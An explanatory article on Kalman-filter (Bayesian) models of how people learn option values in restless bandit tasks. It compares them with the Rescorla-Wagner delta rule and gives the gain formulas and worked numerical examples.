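# Kalman-filter models of how people learn the value of options

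## Bandit tasks and the idea of a learner with beliefs

A Kalman-filter model of reward learning describes mathematically how a person learns the value of several options by trying them. For each option, the learner has an estimate of its average reward and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Both can change after every reward. Psychologists and neuroscientists fit the model to the choices people make in simple gambling tasks, and many of them call it the "Bayesian learner" because it handles uncertainty by the rules of probability. Its main rival is an older, simpler rule that includes the estimate but not the uncertainty. The two models often predict similar choices, which makes it hard to establish whether people keep track of their own uncertainty.

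### Four slot machines

Researchers usually study this kind of learning with a bandit task, in which a player chooses repeatedly among the same few options and sees only the reward of the chosen option. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine, and researchers often call the options arms or bandits.

Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006), in *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, used a version of the bandit task that has since become standard. The player sees four coloured slot machines on a screen and has a second and a half to pick one. The machine spins, and three seconds later the player sees how many points it paid, between 1 and 100. The player never sees what the other three machines would have paid. The game lasts 300 trials, in two sessions of 150, so the player sees 300 of the 1,200 payoffs that the four machines could have given.

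Each machine has a hidden mean, and its individual payoffs follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, around that mean. The variance is the average squared distance of the payoffs from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures their spread in points. In the four-machine task the standard deviation is 4, so the variance is 16. A machine with a mean of 60 pays between 56 and 64 points about two-thirds of the time, and between 52 and 68 about 95 per cent of the time. The variance of single rewards around the current mean is called the observation noise, σo².

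The means also change. On every trial, each one takes a random step with a standard deviation of 2.8 points and moves very slightly back towards 50. This happens whether or not the player chooses that machine, which makes the task a restless bandit. Over ten trials, a mean typically shifts by about eight points. A machine that was worth 60 when the player left it may well be worth 52 or 68 ten trials later, and the player can only find out by playing it again.

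A player who gets 60 from a machine and then 52 has to judge whether the machine got worse or the second payoff was an unlucky draw from a machine that is as good as before. With the settings above, luck accounts for about four-fifths of the variance in the difference between two successive payoffs, and real movement of the mean for about one-fifth. A sensible player would mostly, but not completely, disregard the drop.

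Every choice earns points and also brings information, but the machine that looks best now is often not the one the player would learn most from. Daw and colleagues describe a gambler torn between the option that has been most rewarding so far and a less familiar one that might turn out better. In a restless bandit, this conflict never goes away because the player's knowledge of the neglected machines keeps going out of date.

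### The delta rule

The simplest serious account of learning in such a task is the delta rule. It assigns one estimate to each machine. When a reward arrives, the learner works out the prediction error, which is the reward minus the current estimate for the chosen machine, and moves the estimate by a fixed fraction of that error. The fraction is the learning rate, α:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

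With an estimate of 50, a payoff of 62 and a learning rate of 0.25, this gives

50 + 0.25 × (62 − 50) = 53.

The estimates for the other three machines do not change. Over many visits, each estimate becomes a weighted average of that machine's payoffs, with older payoffs counting for less. At a learning rate of 0.25, the latest payoff carries 25 per cent of the weight, the one before it about 19 per cent, and the one before that about 14 per cent.

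Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed the rule to describe how animals learn that a light or a tone predicts food or a shock. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, trace it to a conference at McMaster University in May 1969 and to a finding by Leon Kamin known as blocking. If an animal has learned that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then presents a tone with the light before giving food, the animal learns very little about the tone, however often the pairing is repeated. Kamin proposed that animals learn from an event only to the extent that it surprises them, and here the animal already expects the food because of the light. Rescorla and Wagner quantified surprise as a prediction error, computed from the summed predictions of all the stimuli present. In a bandit task, the player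 picks one machine at a time, so the sum has only one term.

Siegel and Allan list uses of the rule in research on how people sort things into categories, judge correlations and find strangers attractive. They also note that it is mathematically equivalent to the "least mean squares" rule for training simple artificial networks. The rule became the default that people test more elaborate models against.

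According to *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning*, the learning rate in the original theory was the product of the salience of the two stimuli, meaning how noticeable the signal and the outcome were. It did not depend on how much the animal already knew about them.

### What a fixed learning rate leaves open

A reward should change a person's estimate of an option more when the person knows little about the option than when they know a lot. Suppose a machine's mean payoff never changes, and a player who estimates it at 60 now sees a payoff of 72. If the estimate rests on one earlier payoff, the player should weight the two payoffs equally and raise the estimate to 66. If it rests on fifty earlier payoffs, the new payoff is one of 51 and should raise the estimate by only about a quarter of a point. A delta rule with a learning rate of 0.25 gives 63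 in both cases.

No other fixed learning rate solves the problem. At 0.05 the estimate is steady, but it takes about fourteen visits to close half the gap between a bad first guess and the true mean. At 0.25 it takes only about two and a half visits, but if payoffs scatter by 4 points, the estimate keeps fluctuating around the true mean by about 1.5 points throughout the game.

If a machine's average payoff never changes, a learning rate of 1 for the first payoff, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on keeps the estimate equal to the average of all payoffs so far. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2015) shows that the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate that shrinks in this way converges to the maximum likelihood estimate, the value under which the observed rewards are most probable. This schedule works badly in a restless bandit, where average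 payoffs change over time. By the 200th visit the learning rate is 1/200, so the estimate barely follows the changes. The schedule also fails when the player returns to a machine after ignoring it for thirty trials. The old estimate is stale, so the next payoff should count heavily, but the learning rate is no higher because it depends only on the number of past visits, which hasn't changed.

Animal experiments suggest that the speed of learning varies with what the learner knows. If an experimenter plays a tone many times with no consequence and then starts pairing it with food, the animal learns the connection more slowly than it would with a new tone. Conditioning researchers call this latent inhibition. Gershman points out that the Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot explain it. The animal predicted nothing and nothing came, so the prediction error was zero throughout and the early presentations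 should not have affected later learning. The effect makes sense if those presentations made the animal more certain that the tone meant nothing, and if new evidence changes a belief less when the animal is more certain of it. The most obvious alternative explanation is a change in the animal's attention to the tone.

### Beliefs before and after a reward

A Bayesian learner deals with the problem by holding a distribution of possible means for each machine. For example, a player might think that a machine pays around 50 on average but not be surprised if the true mean were 40 or 60. A normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 expresses that belief fairly well. Its mean is the belief mean, m, which corresponds to the estimate in the delta rule. Its variance is the belief variance, v, which is 100 in this example and measures how unsure the player is about the machine's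 mean.

Statisticians call the belief before a reward the prior and the belief after it the posterior. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. If μ stands for a possible value of the machine's mean and r for the reward, then

p(μ | r) ∝ p(r | μ) × p(μ).

The posterior probability of a given mean is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the payoff if that mean were the true one. A payoff of 62 therefore makes means near 62 more probable relative to means far from it. The posterior is centred closer to 62 than the prior was, and it is narrower because the player has one more piece of evidence. This posterior becomes the prior for the next payoff, after an adjustment for drift if the task is restless.

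If the prior and the payoff noise are both normal, the posterior is also normal, so the learner needs only a mean and a variance for each machine. The Kalman filter is the procedure for updating these two numbers. Like the delta rule, it moves the estimate by a fraction of the prediction error. This fraction, called the Kalman gain, grows with the belief variance relative to the observation noise. Suppose another player also estimates the machine's value at 50, but with a standard deviation of 2. A payoff of 62 would move the less certain player's estimate much further under the filter, whereas the delta rule would move both players' estimates equally.

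Belief variance and observation noise are easy to confuse because both are variances relating to the same machine. Someone who has played an unchanging machine a thousand times knows its mean almost exactly, so their belief variance is close to zero. They still cannot predict the next payoff to better than about 4 points, because the scatter of single payoffs is a property of the machine that experience does not reduce.

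### What the machines do, what the player assumes, what the analyst fits

The same few symbols turn up in this literature for three separate things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

The generating process is the computer program that produces the payoffs. The experimenter wrote this program and knows its exact settings, which are a scatter of 4 points, steps of 2.8 and a weak pull towards 50.

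The assumed process is the player's own idea of how the machines behave. Gershman calls it an "internal model" with three components: a prior over the values to be learned, an assumption about how those values change, and an assumption about how rewards scatter around them. The player has to guess all three, and may suppose that the machines change much faster than they do, or that they don't change at all. Daw and colleagues put a hat over each assumed setting to distinguish it from the true one. The Kalman filter is the best possible learner only if the machines follow the process it assumes. A player who assumes that drifting machines are fixed can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still stay with a machine long after its rewards have fallen.

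The analyst sees the player's choices and payoffs but not their beliefs. To fit a model, the analyst combines a learning rule with a rule that turns estimates into choices (usually softmax, which makes options with higher estimates more likely to be chosen), then searches for the settings that make the player's recorded choices most probable. If a Kalman filter fits well, the player chose roughly as someone with those beliefs would have, but may have reached those choices in another way. Someone who simply pays more attention to machines they haven't played for a long time would produce rather similar data without tracking variance.

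### Where the model came from

The Kalman filter comes from engineering. *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (Kalman, 1960) gave a method for estimating a hidden, changing quantity from noisy measurements, and Kalman published a second paper with Richard Bucy in 1961. The classic use is navigation, where each radar reading of a spacecraft's position is slightly wrong and the craft has moved since the last one. The filter predicts the craft's current position, compares the prediction with the new reading, and corrects it by a fraction of the difference. The fraction is larger when the prediction is uncertain and the reading is reliable. The filter needs to keep only the latest estimate and its uncertainty, so the computer can discard old readings. The method helped steer the Moon flights of the late 1960s, and airliners came to depend on it too. In a restless bandit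 task, the hidden quantity is the drifting mean payoff of a slot machine, and each payoff is a noisy measurement of it.

Psychologists took up the idea some thirty years later, first for animals. Dayan and Kakade (2001), in *Explaining Away in Weight Space*, credit Richard Sutton with suggesting in 1992 that conditioning is a form of statistical inference of this kind, and they extend the idea to a finding called backward blocking. A light and a sound together come before a reward, and then the light alone comes before the same reward. Afterwards the learner expects less from the sound, even though it was absent from the second set of trials. The delta rule can't explain this because it doesn't change the value of an absent stimulus. In the Kalman filter, the early trials establish only what the light and sound are worth together, so evidence that the light is worth more is also evidence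 that the sound is worth less. Dayan and Kakade call backward blocking robust, particularly in people, but add that it does not appear in every animal experiment. A review by Dayan and Yu then discussed the filter alongside psychological theories of attention and evidence on the brain chemicals acetylcholine and norepinephrine. In 2006 Daw and colleagues fitted the filter to people's choices among the four slot machines. It takes a simpler form in this task because the machines drift independently, so a payoff from one gives no information about the others.

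In work on bandit tasks, "Bayesian learner" usually means this filter, but Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues use the name for a different model in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*. Their model tracks the changing probability of an outcome instead of the changing size of a reward. *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults*, from 2026, describes the filter more plainly as ordinary reinforcement learning with an "adaptive learning rate" and fits it alongside the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

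## How one reward changes the estimate and its uncertainty

Two players both estimate a machine's mean payoff at 50, but one's belief has a standard deviation of 10 and the other's has a standard deviation of 2. After a payoff of 62, the less certain player should raise their estimate more. Bayes' rule gives the size of each player's change and how much more certain each should become. The calculation is simplest for a machine whose mean never changes, and drift adds only one step.

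### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies the player's prior belief, a bell curve with mean m and variance v, by the bell curve of the payoff noise:

p(μ | r) ∝ exp[−(μ − m)² / 2v] × exp[−(r − μ)² / 2σo²]

Multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents, and two quadratics in μ add up to another quadratic in μ. The posterior is therefore a bell curve too, with a new mean m′ and a new variance v′. Murphy (2007), in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution*, finds them by expanding the brackets and matching the terms in μ² and μ with those of a normal distribution. This gives

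1/v′ = 1/v + 1/σo²

m′/v′ = m/v + r/σo².

Statisticians call the inverse of a variance a precision. A narrow belief has a high precision, and so does a reward from a machine with little scatter. Each reward adds its own precision, 1/σo², to the precision of the belief. The new mean is an average of the old mean and the reward, weighted by their precisions.

The same result in terms of variances is the usual form of the Kalman filter:

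k = v / (v + σo²)

m′ = m + k(r − m)

v′ = (1 − k)v

The Kalman gain, k, lies between 0 and 1. The estimate moves by that fraction of the prediction error, and the belief variance shrinks by the same fraction. If the belief variance equals the observation noise variance, the gain is one half and the new estimate lies midway between the old one and the reward.

The denominator, v + σo², is the variance of the next payoff, given what the player believes. It is the sum of the player's uncertainty about the machine's mean payoff, v, and the scatter of single payoffs around that mean, σo². The gain is the share of this total that comes from uncertainty about the mean. For the player with a standard deviation of 10, facing a machine with a noise variance of 16, the gain is 100/116, or 86 per cent, so a payoff of 62 moves the estimate from 50 to 60.3. The other player's belief variance is only 4,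 so the gain is 4/20, or 20 per cent, and the same payoff moves the estimate from 50 to 52.4.

More scatter in the rewards lowers the gain. If the noise variance were 400, the less certain player would also have a gain of 0.2. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* explains that the more outcomes vary by chance, the less any single one reveals, so a learner should average over a long period.

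### Two rewards in numbers

Suppose the less certain player gets 70 and then 60 instead. The belief after the first reward is the starting point for the second.

| | Gain | Belief mean | Belief variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reward | – | 50 | 100 |
| After a reward of 70 | 0.86 | 67.2 | 13.8 |
| After a reward of 60 | 0.46 | 63.9 | 7.4 |

The first payoff from an option nearly replaces the player's initial guess about its value. The second payoff gets about half as much weight, because the player now combines it with an estimate based on the first.

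A player who waited and processed both rewards together would reach the same estimate and variance. The precisions add to 1/100 + 2/16 = 0.135, so the variance is 1/0.135 = 7.4. The mean is (50/100 + 130/16)/0.135 = 63.9. The order of the rewards makes no difference either. With 60 first and 70 second, the estimate moves to 58.6 and then to 63.9.

Under the delta rule, the order of payoffs affects the estimate because the latest payoff always has the largest weight. At a learning rate of 0.25, payoffs of 70 and then 60 move an estimate from 50 to 56.3, while 60 and then 70 move it to 56.9. Favoring recent payoffs is sensible if the machine may have changed, but otherwise it wastes information.

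### The mean tracker

The gains follow a simple pattern. If v₀ is the belief variance before any reward, the gain for the nth reward from an option is

k = 1 / (n + σo²/v₀).

In the example, σo²/v₀ is 0.16, so the gains are 1/1.16, 1/2.16, 1/3.16 and so on. The ratio σo²/v₀ is the weight of the player's first guess, measured in rewards. The guess of 50 therefore weighs about as much as a sixth of a reward. For a player who starts with a variance of 4, it weighs as much as four rewards, and the first gain is only 1/5.

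With a very vague prior, the ratio is close to zero and the learning rate is close to 1/n. The estimate is then the plain average of the payoffs so far, and Murphy shows that the belief variance is σo²/n. These learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on suit a machine with a fixed mean, and here they follow from the player's assumptions. A player with a firmer first guess starts with a lower learning rate.

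Researchers often call this version of the filter the Bayesian mean tracker, as in *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*. In a bandit task, it updates only the belief about the chosen option. Speekenbrink (2019), in *Identifiability of Gaussian Bayesian bandit models*, expresses this by setting the gain to zero for every other option. When the screen shows the payoffs of all the options, as in one experiment in *Stimulation uncertainty reveals distinct mechanisms of sensation seeking and impulsivity*, the filter also updates the beliefs about the unchosen options.

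Guo and Yu (2021), in *Revisiting the Role of Uncertainty-Driven Exploration in a (Perceived) Non-Stationary World*, fitted the mean tracker to 21 people who chose among three options with fixed means. Payoffs scattered with a standard deviation of 8, and each belief in the model started at 40 with a standard deviation of 18. In half of the games, players first had to sample one option four times and another twice, and they could not sample the third. The formulas give belief standard deviations of 3.9, 5.4 and 18 points for the three options when free choice begins. A single sample is enough to bring 18 down to 7.3, so most of the uncertainty about an option disappears on the first visit. (A model with drifting means fitted these players better, although the true means never moved.)

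*Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* calls Bayesian mean tracking computationally demanding and gives this as a reason to consider the delta rule. With fixed means and a shared prior, the demand seems slight, because the gain depends only on a constant and n, the number of visits to the option. A player who counted visits to each option could reproduce the filter exactly, so in this case we cannot tell from choices alone whether a player tracks uncertainty or only remembers how often they have tried each option.

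### A shocking reward

After payoffs of 70 and 60, the player in the worked example estimates the machine's mean payoff at 63.9, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The player sees a two-thirds chance that the next payoff will fall within about 5 points of 63.9. The machine pays 5, which is 59 points below the estimate, or about twelve standard deviations of the predicted payoff.

The gain is 0.32, so the estimate drops to 45.3. The belief variance falls from 7.4 to 5.1, as it would have after a payoff of 64. The player is now 95 per cent sure that the mean lies between 41 and 50, a range that contains none of the three payoffs.

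The uncertainty falls by the same amount whatever the reward is, because the reward appears in the equation for the mean but not in the equations for the gain or the variance. Dayan and Kakade describe this result as familiar but "at first sight counterintuitive". The player assumes that the mean cannot change and that the noise variance is certainly 16, so a payoff of 5 can only be extraordinarily bad luck, and it carries as much information about the mean as any other payoff. The calculation does not allow for the possibility that one of those assumptions is wrong.

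An analyst who knew in advance which option a player would choose on each trial could calculate every belief variance before the game began. The size of a reward affects the player's uncertainty only indirectly, by making the player more or less likely to choose that option again.

An older theory of animal learning makes the opposite prediction. Pearce and Hall (1980), in *A Model for Pavlovian Learning*, proposed that animals learn fastest about a signal whose consequences they have recently failed to predict. They called the readiness to learn about a signal its associability, and set it by the size of the last error, whatever its sign:

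associability now = | last outcome − last prediction |

A signal's associability is high when it has just led to a surprise and zero when it predicts its consequences perfectly. Both theories can explain latent inhibition, the slow learning about a tone that is already familiar. In Pearce and Hall's theory, learning is slow because nothing surprising ever followed the tone. The theories make different predictions when something surprising does follow.

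Hall and Pearce trained animals extensively with a tone that signalled a moderate shock, then made it signal a stronger one. These animals learned about the stronger shock more slowly than animals whose earlier training had used a light. A third group had the same training with the tone but heard it twice without a shock just before the switch, and it learned as readily as the group trained with the light. The two presentations without shock should have taught the animals that the tone was harmless, but they sped up learning about the stronger shock. In the mean tracker, two more trials with the tone can only reduce the belief variance further and slow learning.

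Courville, Daw and Touretzky (2006) review this result and several like it in *Bayesian theories of conditioning in a changing world*. In one experiment, animals would normally have ignored a new signal, but they learned about it after the experimenter replaced a footshock with an equally unpleasant dunking in ice water. Courville and colleagues conclude that a Bayesian learner would not show such effects if it assumed that the world never changes or changes at a constant rate, but would if it used surprises to infer how fast the world is changing. Gershman agrees that the filter has this limit and suggests the same remedy.

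*Neural correlates of weighted reward prediction error during reinforcement learning* compared five models of human learning with changing learning rates, and a refined version of Pearce and Hall's rule fitted best. The refined rule smooths surprise over several trials, so one unlucky outcome in a noisy task doesn't raise the learning rate. These results count against the Kalman filter as a complete theory of learning, but they don't show how much is lost by using it in a task where payoffs scatter evenly and large surprises are rare.

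### If the noise is not normal

The filter changes its estimate in proportion to the prediction error, however large the error is. This is right when the noise is normal, since payoffs far from the mean then almost never happen. Suppose the machine has a fault that occasionally makes it pay 5 points, whatever its mean. A player who knew about the fault would almost ignore the 5, whereas the filter lowers its estimate by nearly 19 points. With the right variances, the filter still has the smallest average squared error of any rule that takes a weighted sum of the rewards, but a rule that gives extreme payoffs less weight can have a smaller error.

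Many bandit tasks have machines that either pay or don't, and in these tasks too, uncertainty depends on the outcomes. If a player starts out thinking every payout rate is equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a standard deviation for the rate of about 8 percentage points after ten wins in ten plays, but about 14 after five wins in ten. A rate near one half is harder to estimate because it produces more scatter in the outcomes than a rate near one.

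### If the player does not know the noise variance

A player can be wrong about the noise and still have a good estimate. Suppose the true noise variance is 256 and the player thinks it is 16. With a vague prior, the player's estimate after ten visits is the average of the ten payoffs, the same as if they knew the true variance. But the player is far too confident in that estimate, because their belief standard deviation is 1.3 points, while the typical error of such an average is about 5.

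If the player has to learn the noise variance along with the mean, surprise does affect uncertainty. Murphy also works out this case, in which the spread of the belief about the mean grows with the squared prediction error. If the earlier player, whose estimate is 63.9, gives their guess of 16 for the noise variance as much weight as ten rewards, the standard deviation of their belief about the mean is about 3.0. A payoff of 64 would reduce it to 2.4, but a payoff of 5 would raise it to 9.4.

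The estimate still drops to 45.3, and the learning rate for the next reward is the same whichever payoff came before. In Murphy's formulas, the belief variance is proportional to the noise variance. A surprising payoff suggests that the machine is noisier than the player thought, which makes the player less sure of the mean but also makes the next payoff less informative, and these two effects on the learning rate cancel. Surprise speeds up learning, as in Pearce and Hall's effect, only if the learner takes it as a sign that the machine has changed.

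Analysts who fit the mean tracker usually have to decide what the noise variance represents. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* defines it as the variance of the rewards around their mean. *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps* estimates it from each person's choices and interprets it as an inverse sensitivity, with smaller values producing larger updates. Under this interpretation, it describes the player and need not match how much the machines' rewards vary. If the noise variance is exactly zero, the first reward reduces the belief variance to zero, and the next gain is zero divided by zero. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* uses 0.00001 instead for its riskless options.

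### If the options are related

Suppose a player believes that two machines in the same corner of a casino tend to be good or bad together. A high payoff from one should then raise the estimate for the other. Separate filters cannot do this, because each has only its own mean and variance. The general form of the Kalman filter adds a covariance for every pair of options, which measures how far the player's errors about one are likely to go along with errors about the other. When the player chooses option i, the gain for any option j is

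kⱼ = cov(j, i) / (vᵢ + σo²).

For option i itself, the covariance is its variance, so the formula is the familiar one. If both machines start with an estimate of 50 and a variance of 100, and their covariance is 80, a payoff of 70 from the first raises its estimate to 67.2. It also raises the second machine's estimate to 63.8 and lowers its variance to 45, although the player has never tried that machine.

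Gershman uses this form to explain how animals divide credit among signals that occur together. Suppose a light and a tone both start at a value of 0, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, as in his simulations, but with no drift. They come on together, followed by a reward of 1. Each gets a gain of 1/3, so both values rise to 1/3. The covariance between them becomes −1/3 because the animal has learned only about their sum, as in backward blocking.

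Now the light comes on alone and no reward follows. The prediction error is −1/3. The gain is 0.4 for the light and −0.2 for the tone, so the light's value falls to 0.2 and the absent tone's value rises to 0.4. Matzel and colleagues found this pattern in animals. Training with two signals together left a weak response to each, and presenting one without reward strengthened the response to the other.

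Gershman simulates four effects of this kind, and the filter correctly predicts the direction of all four. Its predictions of their size are less reliable because he assumes that how much animals respond depends only on the reward they expect. He calls this assumption "certainly false", since motivation and the nature of the signal also affect responding.

Richard Sutton's original proposal for conditioning set the covariances to zero, and Dayan and Kakade point out that it therefore could not change the value of an absent signal. In the four-machine task, the machines are independent, so the same simplification does not affect the estimates. A player may still suspect a connection, for example that a bad run on one machine means another is due to pay, and a model with four separate filters cannot represent that belief.

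## Following rewards that drift over time

The mean tracker learns more slowly with experience, which works when an option's mean reward is fixed but not when it drifts. The full Kalman filter corrects this by making the learner slightly less certain about every option on each trial.

### The random walk

The simplest model of a changing option is a random walk:

next mean = current mean + noise.

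The noise is drawn anew on each trial from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σd², the diffusion variance. A step up is as likely as a step down, so the learner has no reason to change the estimate between trials. But the learner becomes less certain, because the mean has moved by an unknown amount. The variances of independent quantities add, so the belief variance v grows by σd². If the steps have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, each trial adds 7.84 to v, and ten trials add 78.4.

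*Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) uses this plain random walk as the general model of a restless bandit. While the player leaves an option unchosen, the mean of the belief about its value stays the same and the variance grows by a fixed amount on every trial. Gershman's model of conditioning applies the same step to the value of every signal.

The word "diffusion" can be confusing because psychologists also use it for drift-diffusion models of response times. In a bandit task, diffusion is the movement of an option's mean from one trial to the next. In a drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence builds up within a single decision until it reaches a threshold, and the time this takes is the predicted response time. *A computational framework for integrating Predictive processes with evidence Accumulation Models (PAM)* (2024) combines the two kinds of model as separate components. A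 filter with a random walk follows the person's beliefs across trials, and an evidence-accumulation model describes each response.

### A weak pull towards the middle

A plain random walk with steps of 2.8 points typically ends up about 48 points from where it started after 300 trials, which is no use in a game that pays between 1 and 100 points. The machines in the task of Daw and colleagues follow a decaying random walk instead:

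next mean = λ × current mean + (1 − λ) × θ + noise.

The decay centre, θ, is 50, and the decay parameter, λ, is 0.9836. On every trial, a mean keeps 98.36 per cent of its distance from 50 and then takes its random step. This pulls a mean of 80 about half a point towards 50, which is too little to notice from one trial to the next. The pull halves the distance over about 42 trials, and in the long run the means follow a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 15.5. If λ is 1, there is no pull and the means follow a plain random walk.

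### Update, then diffuse

A learner who assumes this process goes through a cycle of two steps on every trial. When the reward arrives, the learner updates the belief about the chosen option exactly as in the mean tracker, with a gain of k = v / (v + σo²), and leaves the beliefs about the other options as they are. Then all the options diffuse, including the one just chosen:

new m = λm + (1 − λ)θ

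new v = λ²v + σd².

The variance is multiplied by λ² because it is measured in squared points, so shrinking every distance by 1.64 per cent shrinks the variance by about 3.3 per cent. Adding the diffusion variance then produces a net increase, unless the player was already extremely uncertain.

The player from the earlier example starts with an estimate of 50 and a belief variance of 100, and gets payoffs of 70 and 60 from the same machine.

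| | Gain | Belief mean | Belief variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reward | – | 50 | 100 |
| After a reward of 70 | 0.86 | 67.2 | 13.8 |
| After diffusion | – | 67.0 | 21.2 |
| After a reward of 60 | 0.57 | 63.0 | 9.1 |
| After diffusion | – | 62.8 | 16.7 |

With a fixed mean, the second payoff had a gain of 0.46 and the player's estimate ended at 63.9. When the mean drifts, the second payoff gets more weight because the first is already slightly out of date.

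If the machine now pays 5, the gain is 0.51 and the estimate falls to about 33, compared with 45 in the mean tracker. As in the mean tracker, the size of the surprise does not affect the belief variance.

Some papers define v as the uncertainty left after the last reward instead of the uncertainty just before the next one. Piray and Daw (2020), in *A simple model for learning in volatile environments*, therefore add the diffusion variance inside the formula for the gain, which becomes (v + σd²) / (v + σd² + σo²). The estimates are the same, but in the table v would be 13.8 under this definition and 21.2 under the other, so the definition matters when comparing reported variances.

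### Where the gain settles

If the player keeps choosing the same machine, the gains run 0.86, 0.57, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and then stay at 0.49. The reason is easiest to see with the plain random walk. Each reward reduces the belief variance by kv, and each diffusion step increases it by σd². The variance stops changing when the two are equal:

kv = σd².

Rearranging the definition of the gain gives v = σo² × k/(1 − k). Putting this into the first equation leaves an equation with only the gain and the two noise variances:

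k² / (1 − k) = σd² / σo².

For the four machines, the right-hand side is 7.84/16 = 0.49, which gives a gain of 0.497. The ratio and the gain are this close only by coincidence. The weak pull towards 50 makes each machine's mean slightly more predictable, which lowers the gain to 0.491. If the player chooses the same machine every time, the variance of their belief about its mean alternates between 15.4 before each reward and 7.9 after it, so even right after a payoff the standard deviation is 2.8 points.

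When the gain is about one half, the latest payoff carries half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth. This is a delta rule with a learning rate of one half. Möller, Manohar and Bogacz (2022), in *Uncertainty–guided learning with scaled prediction errors in the basal ganglia*, derive the same result and point out that once its gain settles, the filter is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with the best fixed learning rate for that amount of drift and noise. A learner who had found this rate by trial and error, or been born with it, would not need to represent uncertainty. With the decaying walk the match is not quite exact, because the filter also moves the estimate towards 50 by up to a fraction of a point on each trial.

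The equation has an explicit solution. If q stands for σd²/σo², then

k = ½(−q + √(q² + 4q)).

Waltz, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration*, use this settled gain, which they call the asymptotic learning rate, as a model parameter in place of the diffusion variance. Their players, 108 people with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and 33 healthy volunteers, chose between two slot machines in short games and were told that each machine's average would stay the same throughout a game. The researchers still included drift in the model to allow for people who give too much weight to the latest payoffs. If a player with no firm first guess sees payoffs of 60, 50 and then 40 from one machine, the estimate is 50 assuming a fixed mean and 46.7 assuming drift in the same proportion to noise as in the four-machine task.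 With the payoffs in reverse order, the estimate assuming drift is 53.3.

A positive diffusion variance in a fitted model can mean that the player believes the machines change, or that the player forgets or neglects older payoffs. The filter gives the same estimates in both cases.

### Drift raises the gain and noise lowers it

The settled gain depends only on the ratio of the two variances. The following values are for a plain random walk and an option that the player chooses on every trial. The belief standard deviation is its value just before a reward.

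| Typical step (σd) | Scatter of payoffs (σo) | Belief standard deviation | Settled gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| 5.6 | 4 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 | 8 | 5.2 | 0.29 |
| 5.6 | 8 | 7.9 | 0.50 |

Larger steps and more scatter both make the player less certain of the mean, but they change the gain in opposite directions. Piray and Daw (2021) explain why in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*. Larger steps raise the gain because the mean has probably changed since the last payoff, which makes old evidence less informative. More scatter lowers the gain, as in the mean tracker, because each new payoff is less informative. Doubling both leaves the gain unchanged because old and new evidence become less informative in the same proportion.

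Möller and colleagues simulated a reward whose mean drifted in steps with a standard deviation of 1, and gave it to delta-rule learners with various fixed learning rates. Learners with low rates lagged behind real changes when payoffs scattered little, and those with high rates followed chance fluctuations when payoffs scattered a lot. The best learning rate fell as the noise increased, and no learner could do better than a Kalman filter with the correct variances. They also give an approximation for noisy rewards: if σo is much larger than σd, the settled gain is roughly σd/σo. When σo is ten times σd, this gives 0.10, close to the exact value of 0.095. For the four machines it gives 0.70, which is far too high.

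Only the ratios between the variances matter, so an analyst can choose the scale. *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* sets the observation noise to 1 and measures the other variances relative to it. The initial belief variance then determines how fast a person learns at first, and the diffusion variance how fast they learn later.

The filter's settings are worth checking in any paper that uses it, because choices that look minor can fix the learning rate. *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults* uses a single noise value as both the observation noise and the diffusion variance, so their ratio is always 1 and the settled gain is 0.62 whatever that value is. Two people with different noise values would learn at different speeds early on but at the same speed after a few visits to an option. Tuzsus, Brands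 and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners in Restless Bandit Problems*, use the same λ, θ and σo as Daw and colleagues but give the diffusion variance as 4 instead of 7.84, which lowers the settled gain to 0.38. They also start every machine with a belief variance of 4, so the gain is only 0.20 for the first payoff from an unknown machine and then rises with experience, whereas it usually falls.

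The player's own assumptions may be quite different. In the 2006 study, for example, the best-fitting σd was many times the true value.

### Options that the player leaves alone

Möller and colleagues note that a Kalman filter's uncertainty changes only early in learning and then stays constant. This holds when the learner tracks a single reward and sees it on every trial. In a bandit task, the player sees the payoff of only one of several options on each trial, so the uncertainty about most of them is growing at any given moment.

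Suppose a player has been choosing one machine steadily, estimates its value at 70 after the last payoff, and then switches to the other three. With the settings of the four-machine task, the player's belief about the first machine changes as follows.

| Diffusion steps since the last payoff | Belief mean | Belief standard deviation | Gain for the next payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.7 | 3.9 | 0.49 |
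| 5 | 68.4 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 67.0 | 8.6 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 62.2 | 12.4 | 0.91 |
| Very many | 50 | 15.5 | 0.94 |

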